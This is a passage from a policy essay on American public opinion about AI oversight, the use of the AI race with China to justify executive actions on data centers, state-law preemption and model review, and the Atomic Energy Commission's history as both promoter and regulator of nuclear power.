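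The group wants to persuade voters, which affects how much to trust each of its results. Some of its messages present disputed claims about water and power as "the truth", and it reports that every piece of information it gave voters moved them toward support. Those shifts are probably larger than a real campaign would produce. But the group has good reason to find out which of its arguments work best, and no obvious reason to play down the one about China. It advises supporters of data centers to use the China argument to reinforce economic arguments, mainly with Republicans.

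### Who should be in charge

Americans strongly favor oversight of AI in general. Sargent and colleagues asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable systems for safety, and 78% rated it 6 or higher out of 10, with 48% choosing 10. Opinions on who should do the monitoring are much less settled.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 52% want the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% want the states to, and 33% are unsure. Wanting the federal government to lead does not necessarily mean wanting to stop states from regulating. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of likely voters on preemption, meaning federal law that displaces state rules. In that poll, 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law and 20% would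 let them do so indefinitely. Among Republicans, only 20% favored a complete bar. The report also found that respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%.

Vigers and Lall report on a Gallup survey in which people could name more than one rule-maker. In it, 54% wanted the government to write rules for AI companies, 53% wanted the companies to write a shared set together, and only 16% would let each company write its own. Although most people wanted the government to write rules, more wanted independent experts (72%) than the government (48%) to test AI systems before release.

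*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for governing AI, whose features varied at random so that researchers could measure the effect of each one. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether the government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Large surveys rarely ask people to weigh all these features at once. Across the seven countries, putting safety first rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of the other features.

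The 2,012 Americans in the study preferred safety to innovation and government to firms, and had no clear preference between national and international rules. Rivalry with China was not among the features the study tested, so we don't know whether mentioning it would have changed the answers. The lack of a preference for national rules is some evidence against the idea that the race has persuaded Americans to keep control of AI at home.

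People who want the government to regulate AI don't necessarily trust the people who run it. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither party could do a good job. In May, the Rainey Center had found that voters trusted the parties about equally on AI (38% to 37%) and called this an asset. But its only answer choices were "Democrats", "Republicans" and "Not sure", so voters who distrusted both had no way to say so. The AP-NORC result suggests that there were many such voters.

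In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October, most voters said that the administration and Congress don't take the risks of AI seriously, and also wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). Many people therefore want rules from officials who they think do not take the problem seriously.

Researchers disagree about whether trust in government makes people more willing to see it regulate AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link in the seven countries they studied. They asked only whether AI requires regulation, which is easier to agree with than a ban, and they pooled very different political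 systems. Whichever finding is right, support for regulation can't be used to measure trust in regulators, because the two are at most loosely connected.

### What worry about China predicts

If the race argument damages trust in national oversight, the people who worry most about China might avoid choosing the US government to run AI systems. Sargent and colleagues provide a way to check this by asking respondents whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, no oversight, and "none of the above". "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

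They then fitted a multinomial logit model, a standard method for studying a choice among several options that have no natural order. The model takes one option as a baseline, in this case "none of the above". It then estimates how each characteristic of a respondent changes the odds of choosing another option instead. The odds are simply one probability divided by the other, so someone with a 40% chance of choosing the government and a 20% chance of choosing "none of the above" has odds of 2. For the US government, the model has this form:

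log(odds) = constant + 0.135 × concern about China + terms for the other characteristics

Concern runs from 0 to 10. One extra point multiplies the odds by e^0.135, which is about 1.14, and this number is called the odds ratio. Ten extra points multiply the odds by e^1.35, or about 3.9. Suppose that someone with no concern about China is four times as likely to say "none of the above" as to choose the government, so the odds are 0.25. The model would give an otherwise identical person whose concern is 10 odds of about 0.96, which makes the two answers almost equally likely. Here are the estimates for all the options:

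| Option, compared with "none of the above" | Coefficient for concern about China | Odds ratio per point | Odds ratio over ten points | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government | 0.135 | 1.14 | 3.9 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Private firms | 0.108 | 1.11 | 2.9 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Foreign government | 0.113 | 1.12 | 3.1 | No |
| Public-private partnership | 0.044 | 1.04 | 1.6 | No |
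| No oversight necessary | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.0 | No |
| Multinational partnership | −0.046 | 0.96 | 0.6 | No |

People who worry more about China are more likely to trust American institutions with AI, but the estimated effect of that worry on choosing a multinational body is close to zero. Sargent and colleagues infer that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans will accept governance by institutions outside the country. The coefficients support a weaker claim, that worry about China seems to make people more likely to choose American institutions without making them less likely to choose international ones, at least when the comparison is with "none of the above". The best predictor of choosing a multinational partnership was how strongly people believed that someone should monitor AI, with a coefficient of 0.208 per point.

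These results count against a simple claim that the race argument lowers trust in national oversight. They cannot settle the matter, because a correlation in a single survey has several possible causes, the most obvious being politics. The model controls for age, income and sex, but not for party or general trust in government. In spring 2025 a Republican had just returned to the White House. Republicans tend to care more about winning the AI race, and partisans tend to trust Washington more when their own party runs it. Those two tendencies could produce much of the correlation even if the race argument had no effect on trust.

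The survey also measured worry about China, which is different from exposure to the race argument. Many people worried about China long before they heard about an AI race, and some who have often heard the argument do not believe it. A person who chooses the government to "manage and operate" AI may want it to build powerful systems and beat China with them. That confidence in the government's ability to compete is different from trusting a regulator to stop dangerous projects, including the government's own.

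Even the baseline, "none of the above," is ambiguous. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have meant that they trusted none of the listed bodies. If most had no opinion, part of the coefficient may reflect firmer opinions among people who worry about China. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because firmer opinions should also have raised support for the multinational option.

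### What experiments have tested

An experiment can get around these problems by assigning people at random to hear an argument or not. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the best-known one on the AI race in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the research group where Dafoe worked, describes the design. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then also read one of three short news articles:

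- A senior National Security Council official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two policies: investing more in military AI to keep up with China, and working with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with the investment policy by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. Many people did not see the two policies as alternatives, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment.

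The experiment does not show that the race argument fails to persuade, because all participants, including those who saw no article, had already read that a race was under way. It therefore measured the added effect of reading about the race again. It also took place before ChatGPT, when few Americans had used an AI system like it, and it asked about military policy, not trust in any institution.

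More recent experiments are related to the subject but do not test it directly. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu ran a pilot with 199 Americans in which they varied whether a fictional technology was domestic, from a friendly country or from a competitor. Respondents most wanted the government to encourage domestic technology, and least wanted it to encourage an advanced technology from a competitor. The sample is very small, and Zhang and Zu asked what the government should do about the technology, not how much respondents trusted the government to do it.

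In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive ones lowered support for regulation. This shows that a brief message can change how much oversight people want, which makes it more plausible that a message about China could do the same. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that measures support for AI regulation, among other outcomes, but uses videos about technology and jobs and includes no message about an AI race.

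No experiment through 2026 seems to have measured how the race argument affects trust in an AI regulator, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. Such a test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could describe one decision by a named agency, such as approving a data center without a public hearing, and randomly vary the reason the agency gives. Some participants would read that China was catching up, others that the project would bring jobs, and others would be given no reason. The researchers would then ask participants whether the agency seemed competent, honest and concerned with people like them.

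The answers would show how people first react to the argument, but not how a resident feels years later, after living with the decision and learning whether the reason was true.

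## Powers the race argument has been used to justify

Most Americans tell pollsters that staying ahead of China is not worth looser safety rules or strained local services. The federal government has pursued that lead anyway, mostly through executive orders, which tell agencies how to use powers they already have. These orders don't need a vote in Congress, but they cannot make new law, and a later president can revoke them.

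The measures since 2025 vary widely in how much they rely on the race argument and in whose authority they push aside.

### Permits and federal land

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, President Trump signed an order to speed up data center construction. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also covers the power lines, pipelines, turbines and chip factories that data centers depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load, if it "protects national security", or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A large commercial data center therefore qualifies on size alone, without any finding that it serves national security. The order mentions no race or rival, and it gives a security reason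 only in its opening, which lists data centers among plans for technologies essential to national security, prosperity and science.

Its main target is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. Agencies must look for categorical exclusions, which exempt certain kinds of action from detailed study, and write new ones for these projects on "any sufficient basis" that each agency determines. When federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid does not trigger the law. A $2 billion campus could receive $900 million in federal loans without the loans triggering a review. Wildlife agencies are to assess common construction activities once for the next ten years, rather than project by project.

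The order reduces the influence of federal reviewers and of members of the public who would have commented on their studies, but county zoning boards keep their powers. A privately financed data center on private land often needed no federal environmental study even before the order, so a resident angry about a rushed county hearing usually can't blame the order. Someone living along the route of a new gas pipeline may have more reason to. One provision could make reviews easier for the public to follow, since it allows a federal permitting council to post projects and their review schedules on a public dashboard.

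Local governments have much less say over federal land, because their zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government. Trump's order tells the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to offer sites. It also revoked a January 2025 order by President Biden that had opened federal land to AI data centers and asked developers to bring clean power. The day after Trump signed, the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four were part of the Cold War nuclear complex, so people living nearby have received federal assurances before.

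Supporters mainly argue that review takes too long. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) holds that private companies cannot keep the lead if "bureaucratic red tape" encumbers them, and a review lasting years is a serious problem when chips go out of date faster than that. Critics reply that residents learn from the review what a turbine will emit, and that it is sometimes their only chance to object. Trump's order is milder than the Energy Mobilization Board, which President Jimmy Carter proposed in 1979 to push energy projects past slow permitting agencies. But Carter's proposal went to a vote in Congress, where the House rejected it, while Trump's order took effect without one.

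### Emergency orders to power plants

The Energy Department's emergency orders are the clearest use of exceptional powers in this period. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. Secretaries had mostly used it for storms and heat waves. In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, about a week before its owner, Consumers Energy, was due to close it. The head of Michigan's utility commission said there was no emergency. Wright renewed the order about every 90 days for the rest of the year and used the same power to keep other plants open.

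The race argument plays an indirect part here. The orders cite the risk of regional power shortages, but in April 2025 Trump had told the department to make more systematic use of Section 202(c), and he gave demand from AI data centers as one cause of the strain on the grid. A real shortage would justify the power, since a blackout can kill people. But an emergency that an official extends every three months starts to resemble the routine administration that the Paris School describes.

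These orders override state-approved plans for when power plants open and close, and customers pay the resulting costs. Federal regulators let Consumers Energy recover its costs from electricity users across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the orders in federal court.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform, the Genesis Mission. The order describes a race for technological dominance and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, wartime language as strong as any in this group of measures.

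Yet the order takes very little power from anyone. According to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*, it sets deadlines of up to 270 days, the last for initial operation, but names no budget and no scientific results the platform must achieve. That last deadline fell in August 2026. Congress still decides how much money the department gets, and no resident loses a hearing because a laboratory shares its data. A person who objects to the order's wartime language may therefore be objecting to an ordinary science program.

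The Energy Department offers land to data center developers and also decides which power plants face an emergency. People who doubt its judgment about the grid therefore have a reason to suspect that it is favoring its own AI projects.

### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order seeking to override state AI laws, after Congress had declined to do so by statute. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and another attempt to block them failed that autumn. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes that members of both parties criticized these efforts and some governors resisted them.

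*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) states that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It then complains that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some reach beyond a state's borders. Each complaint would be as strong or as weak if China had no AI industry. The text uses the urgency of the race to justify acting before Congress has agreed on a national standard.

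The order cannot cancel a state law, because only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can do that. It works through pressure:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to leftover money from a federal broadband program, as far as the law allows.
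- Other agencies must consider denying discretionary grants to states that pass such laws, unless the states promise not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law against deception overrides state rules on what AI models produce.

A legislature could give in to this pressure even if no court had found its law invalid. Congress provided the broadband money to connect households to the internet, so the grant conditions also change a bargain Congress made.

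Supporters of the order often cite its exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but these apply only to the bill that White House advisers must draft for Congress, not to the lawsuits or the grant conditions. Even in that bill, general permitting reforms could affect data centers.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in January 2026. Trump presented his legislative framework in March, according to the White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft, the Great American AI Act. Under its central bargain, quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and for three years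 states could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of the leading companies twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

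Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would go further in regulating AI companies, by imposing a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, and in limiting the states, by overriding their AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It was still a draft in September 2026. If Congress overrode state laws by statute, there would at least be a vote and named supporters, which the December order lacks.

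The patchwork argument has some force, since a small company struggles to follow many different rules. But OpenAI's own proposal weakens the claim that the leading states' rules are unbearable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this proposal, under which Congress would first write measures from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar the states from adding their own. OpenAI seems to object to the number of rule-makers more than to the rules, since it would keep much of what they wrote. The proposal would also freeze the rules while the technology changes every few months.

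### Secret tests for powerful models

In spring 2026, the race argument conflicted with the fear of an actual threat. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It could help hospitals and banks repair their systems or help criminals attack them. The White House drafted an order asking developers to let the government examine such models before release, and invited company leaders to a signing in May.

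It then called off the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), by Frazier and Rozenshtein, attributes the reversal to a few last-minute calls and notes that the order was so deferential to the industry that it claimed no mandatory authority. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands-on AI oversight* (2026) says Trump reportedly worried that the order would handicap American companies against Chinese models. The draft reportedly asked for access up to 90 days before release, and the version Trump signed on June 2 asks for up to 30. This is the most direct evidence that the race argument has weakened a specific check on AI, although it rests on press accounts of what the president said.

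The signed White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily share those models and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

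Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes controls that removed both Mythos and Fable, the public version, from public access. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, instead describes a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

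Later that June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. *License to model* (2026), a guide from the law firm HSF Kramer, calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'" because it is backed by the threat of export controls. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes further and calls it a licensing system that Congress never authorized. OpenAI did agree to the delay, and this one case could reflect caution as easily as coercion, though the company had just seen what happened to a competitor.

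The administration finished the voluntary framework in August and chose not to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry could not see which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the June order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told the outlet that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". People briefed on the text told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Many of the strongest models from China, the rival in the race argument, are open, so the review misses them.

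There is a good case for keeping some of this secret, because a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the case for secrecy applies to the contents of the tests, not to who decides, how a company can appeal or which partners get early access. Outsiders would need to know those things to judge whether the system is fair.

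The think tank worries that an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other party without anyone knowing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, fears that approval conditions could shift from blocking cyberweapons to requiring that a model agree with federal policy. Neither abuse has come to light, but under these rules the public would have trouble telling a fair system from an unfair one.

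The measures differ a good deal in legal standing:

| Measure | Whose power it reduces | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data center permitting order (July 2025) | Federal environmental reviewers and the public that comments on their work | Signed, with much of the detail left to agency rules |
| Emergency orders to power plants (from May 2025) | State utility regulators and plant owners | Binding as soon as issued, then renewed, and challenged in court |
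| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Nobody directly | Signed, with no budget in the order |
| Order against state AI laws (December 2025) | State legislatures, and Congress as the body that decides on preemption | Signed, but unable to void a state law by itself |
| Model review (June 2026) | Formally nobody, in practice AI developers | Signed, with a voluntary framework that the White House has not published |
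| House and Senate bills | State legislatures, and developers under the Senate version | Drafts as of June and September 2026 |

### Who oversees AI now

No single American agency regulates AI. The federal body with the most expertise in testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told it to evaluate and "enhance" American innovation, examine rivals' systems and resist burdensome foreign rules. He also told it to keep testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

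CAISI therefore both promotes AI and checks it, two roles that Congress once gave the Atomic Energy Commission for nuclear power. Unlike the Commission, CAISI cannot license or punish companies. It tests models before release only when companies agree, and no law requires it to publish its findings. In late 2024, under its old name, it published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its best-known report after it was renamed found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, were less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well be accurate, but a skeptical reader will still want to know whether CAISI would publish an equally unflattering report about an American company.

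The June 2026 order gives the NSA, whose work is secret by design, the decision about which models to review, and it does not mention CAISI. Gallup found that Americans prefer independent experts to the government as testers, and the order moves that work further from the public.

State governments have the strongest legal duties to inform the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The office must publish anonymized yearly summaries of these reports. New York's RAISE Act also requires incident reports. But Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the state laws do not cover a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The European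 Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

States also promote the industry they oversee. Many offer tax breaks to attract data centers while their utility commissions decide who pays for the new power lines. Different officials usually handle these tasks and can disagree in public, which makes the conflict easier to see than it is inside one agency.

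The newest body is the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The force's stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

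The membership matters for trust. Ferguson leads the agency that protects consumers from deceptive companies, and he now also helps lead a body whose first purpose is to keep an industry ahead. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for campaigns warning that AI regulation would help China. Clayton, by contrast, has experience policing powerful companies as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

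When Trump announced the task force, he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, according to a report carried by Deccan Chronicle (*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). That period began on October 15, when the task force adopted its charter (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027.

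So far the task force has acted partly as a check. Its leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents "will not be tolerated", and Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. But its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, and the accord that AI executives signed in September is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". If a company reports late, the government could presumably punish it only with measures it has already used, such as export controls.

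| Body | Promotes AI | Checks AI | Duty to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Yes, by mandate | Yes, through voluntary tests | None in statute |
| NSA, under the June 2026 order | Indirectly, through a policy of AI dominance | Yes, by deciding which models the review covers | None, and the tests are classified |
| State governments | Often, through tax breaks | Yes, by law | Yes, in California, on developers and the state |
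| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, as its stated purpose | Yes, through warnings and planned incident reports | None in Trump's announcement |

The federal government also buys from AI companies whose models it reviews. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

### The British comparison

Britain made a similar change in wording four months before the United States. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis toward weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and free speech. The institute is part of the department that also promotes the technology industry. Like CAISI, it depends on companies' cooperation, but it regularly publishes research on the risks of the models it studies. A body with a security mandate can therefore be open about its work,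 at least when it is civilian and treats publication as part of its job.

The UK had already designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy and water. The designation mainly brings government help during cyberattacks and outages and does not by itself grant planning permission. Ministers used separate powers to approve several data centers that local councils had refused. Campaigners went to court over one of these approvals, at Iver in Buckinghamshire, and in early 2026 the government conceded that its decision was flawed. The campaigners could win because the approval was a public document with reasons that a judge could examine.

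## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest American precedent for a body that both promotes and regulates a technology. It began by running the country's nuclear weapons program, then spent twenty years promoting and regulating private nuclear power, until Congress abolished it in 1974. In those years companies needed its permission to build or run a power reactor.

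Congress created the AEC as relations with the Soviet Union were worsening. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it called the bomb's military significance "evident" and said that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses would change society. Five commissioners took over the wartime Manhattan Project in January 1947. Under the act, the AEC owned all the material that could fuel a bomb, and companies could not build reactors commercially or see most of the technical data. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC, and the rest of Congress usually followed the committee's advice. Few outsiders could check what the AEC told them.

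The fullest history of the AEC as a regulator comes from historians employed by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The main works are Walker (1992), *Containing the Atom*, and a shorter overview, Walker and Wellock (2010), *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. The NRC has an interest in how that history is told, and in a blog post the NRC (2014) credited separating regulation from promotion with "ensuring credible oversight". But Walker had full access to the records and often defends the AEC against its critics, which makes his own criticisms more believable.

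### A race to build power plants

Forecasters in the early 1950s expected the United States to need nuclear electricity eventually, but not soon. The urgency came from fear of falling behind. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won. Britain's progress also worried officials. Walker and Wellock conclude that Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 partly to meet distant energy needs, but mostly to keep the American lead, raise the country's prestige and show that the atom had peaceful uses.

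The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC a legal duty both to promote the industry and to regulate it. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons.

Companies hesitated because reactors were expensive and an accident could ruin them. In 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories, subsidize their own research and waive nuclear fuel charges for seven years. Democrats on the Joint Committee thought this was too slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the government build six reactors itself, and their supporters argued that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. The bill narrowly failed, but it put the AEC under heavy pressure to show that private industry could build reactors.

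The AEC therefore needed the projects it was supposed to judge. Willard Libby, another commissioner, said in 1955 that the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock think the AEC considered growth more urgent than safety, though not more important. They think it found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors.

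### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, designed to make more fuel than it used. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary reactors. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard".

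The public learned of these doubts because two commissioners spoke carelessly or too frankly. In June Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a congressional hearing that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he would attend, though the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray disclosed the panel's conclusions. The Joint Committee asked for the report, but the AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. The AEC also refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan, saying it was an internal document.

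On August 2 the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

The AEC argued that permission to build a reactor was not permission to run it. The company still had to answer the panel's questions before it could get an operating license, and it had agreed to do the necessary tests. This was a reasonable way to handle a new technology, since nobody could settle every question on paper. But it meant that the AEC would make its final safety decision after the plant was built, when refusing a license would be most costly for the company and most embarrassing for the AEC.

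Several labor unions, including the auto workers, challenged the permit. *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, explains that a federal appeals court set the permit aside in 1960. The court held that the AEC had to make the same safety findings before construction as before operation, and that the 1954 act did not authorize a reactor so near a large population. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers* (1961). The Court confirmed the AEC's right to decide, but the unions, the governor and leading Democrats in Congress had come to doubt what the agency told them. Critics cited an October 1966 accident at the plant for years afterward.

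The dispute also led Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, to write provisions that made the safety panel permanent, opened its licensing reports to the public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all of them but muted its objections because Anderson had attached the provisions to a bill it badly wanted, which limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident.

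### The price of an accident

Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but companies feared that a serious accident would cost much more. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that without a government program, his company would stop work on a reactor it was already building near Chicago.

The Joint Committee asked the AEC to estimate how likely a major accident was and how much damage it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote the report, WASH-740. They guessed that the chance of a catastrophe was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and stressed that they had too little experience to be sure. In the worst case they considered, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

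In August 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to add $500 million to the $60 million from private insurers. The $500 million was an arbitrary compromise between unlimited coverage and none. The total was 8% of the property damage in the worst case, and victims would have to ask Congress for the rest. Supporters could fairly say that the law guaranteed victims far more than a bankrupt utility could pay, but it also protected the industry from the full cost of its risks. Walker and Wellock call its motive largely promotional.

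The law was due to expire in 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Holifield casually asked James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, to update the accident study before seeking an extension, and Ramey agreed. The AEC turned again to Brookhaven, and the results alarmed everyone involved. Reactors had grown, so they held more radioactive material. The scientists would not assume that safety equipment would work, because their task was to describe the worst accident that nobody could rule out. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths, and Brookhaven soon dropped casualty figures from the study. The study still projected $17 billion in damage, and the scientists said that an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

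The AEC also wanted a reassuring estimate of how unlikely such an accident was. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, whose analysts had about 1,500 reactor-years of operation to work with (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. This matches a standard calculation, in which a risk of one in 500 gives a (499/500)^1500, or about 5%, chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. The analysts could therefore reject higher risks, but the record was too short to prove that the risk was tiny. Experts believed the real chance was far smaller, perhaps one in a billion, but they were relying on judgment.

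The AEC faced a dilemma because frightening figures would help opponents of nuclear power, above all the coal lobby, while reassuring figures would lead people to ask why the industry needed government insurance. Commissioner John Palfrey warned his colleagues that they were about to call the risk small enough to impose on large populations but too large for manufacturers to bear, and that hiding the study would make them look worse.

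The other commissioners chose to hide the new study, which industry reviewers had urged the AEC not to publish. In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He wrote that an accident was less likely than the 1957 study had suggested but that its consequences could be "substantially more". He gave no figures and did not mention the drafts. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the new study, and Congress extended the insurance program.

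The deception was serious, but it can't explain why public confidence fell in the late 1960s, because most people did not know about it then and critics were still quoting the 1957 figures. It is better evidence of how the AEC behaved when its duties to promote and regulate atomic energy conflicted. In Walker's account, officials worried about the coal lobby, public opinion and the insurance law, and did not claim that publishing would help the Soviet Union.

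### The boom and its critics

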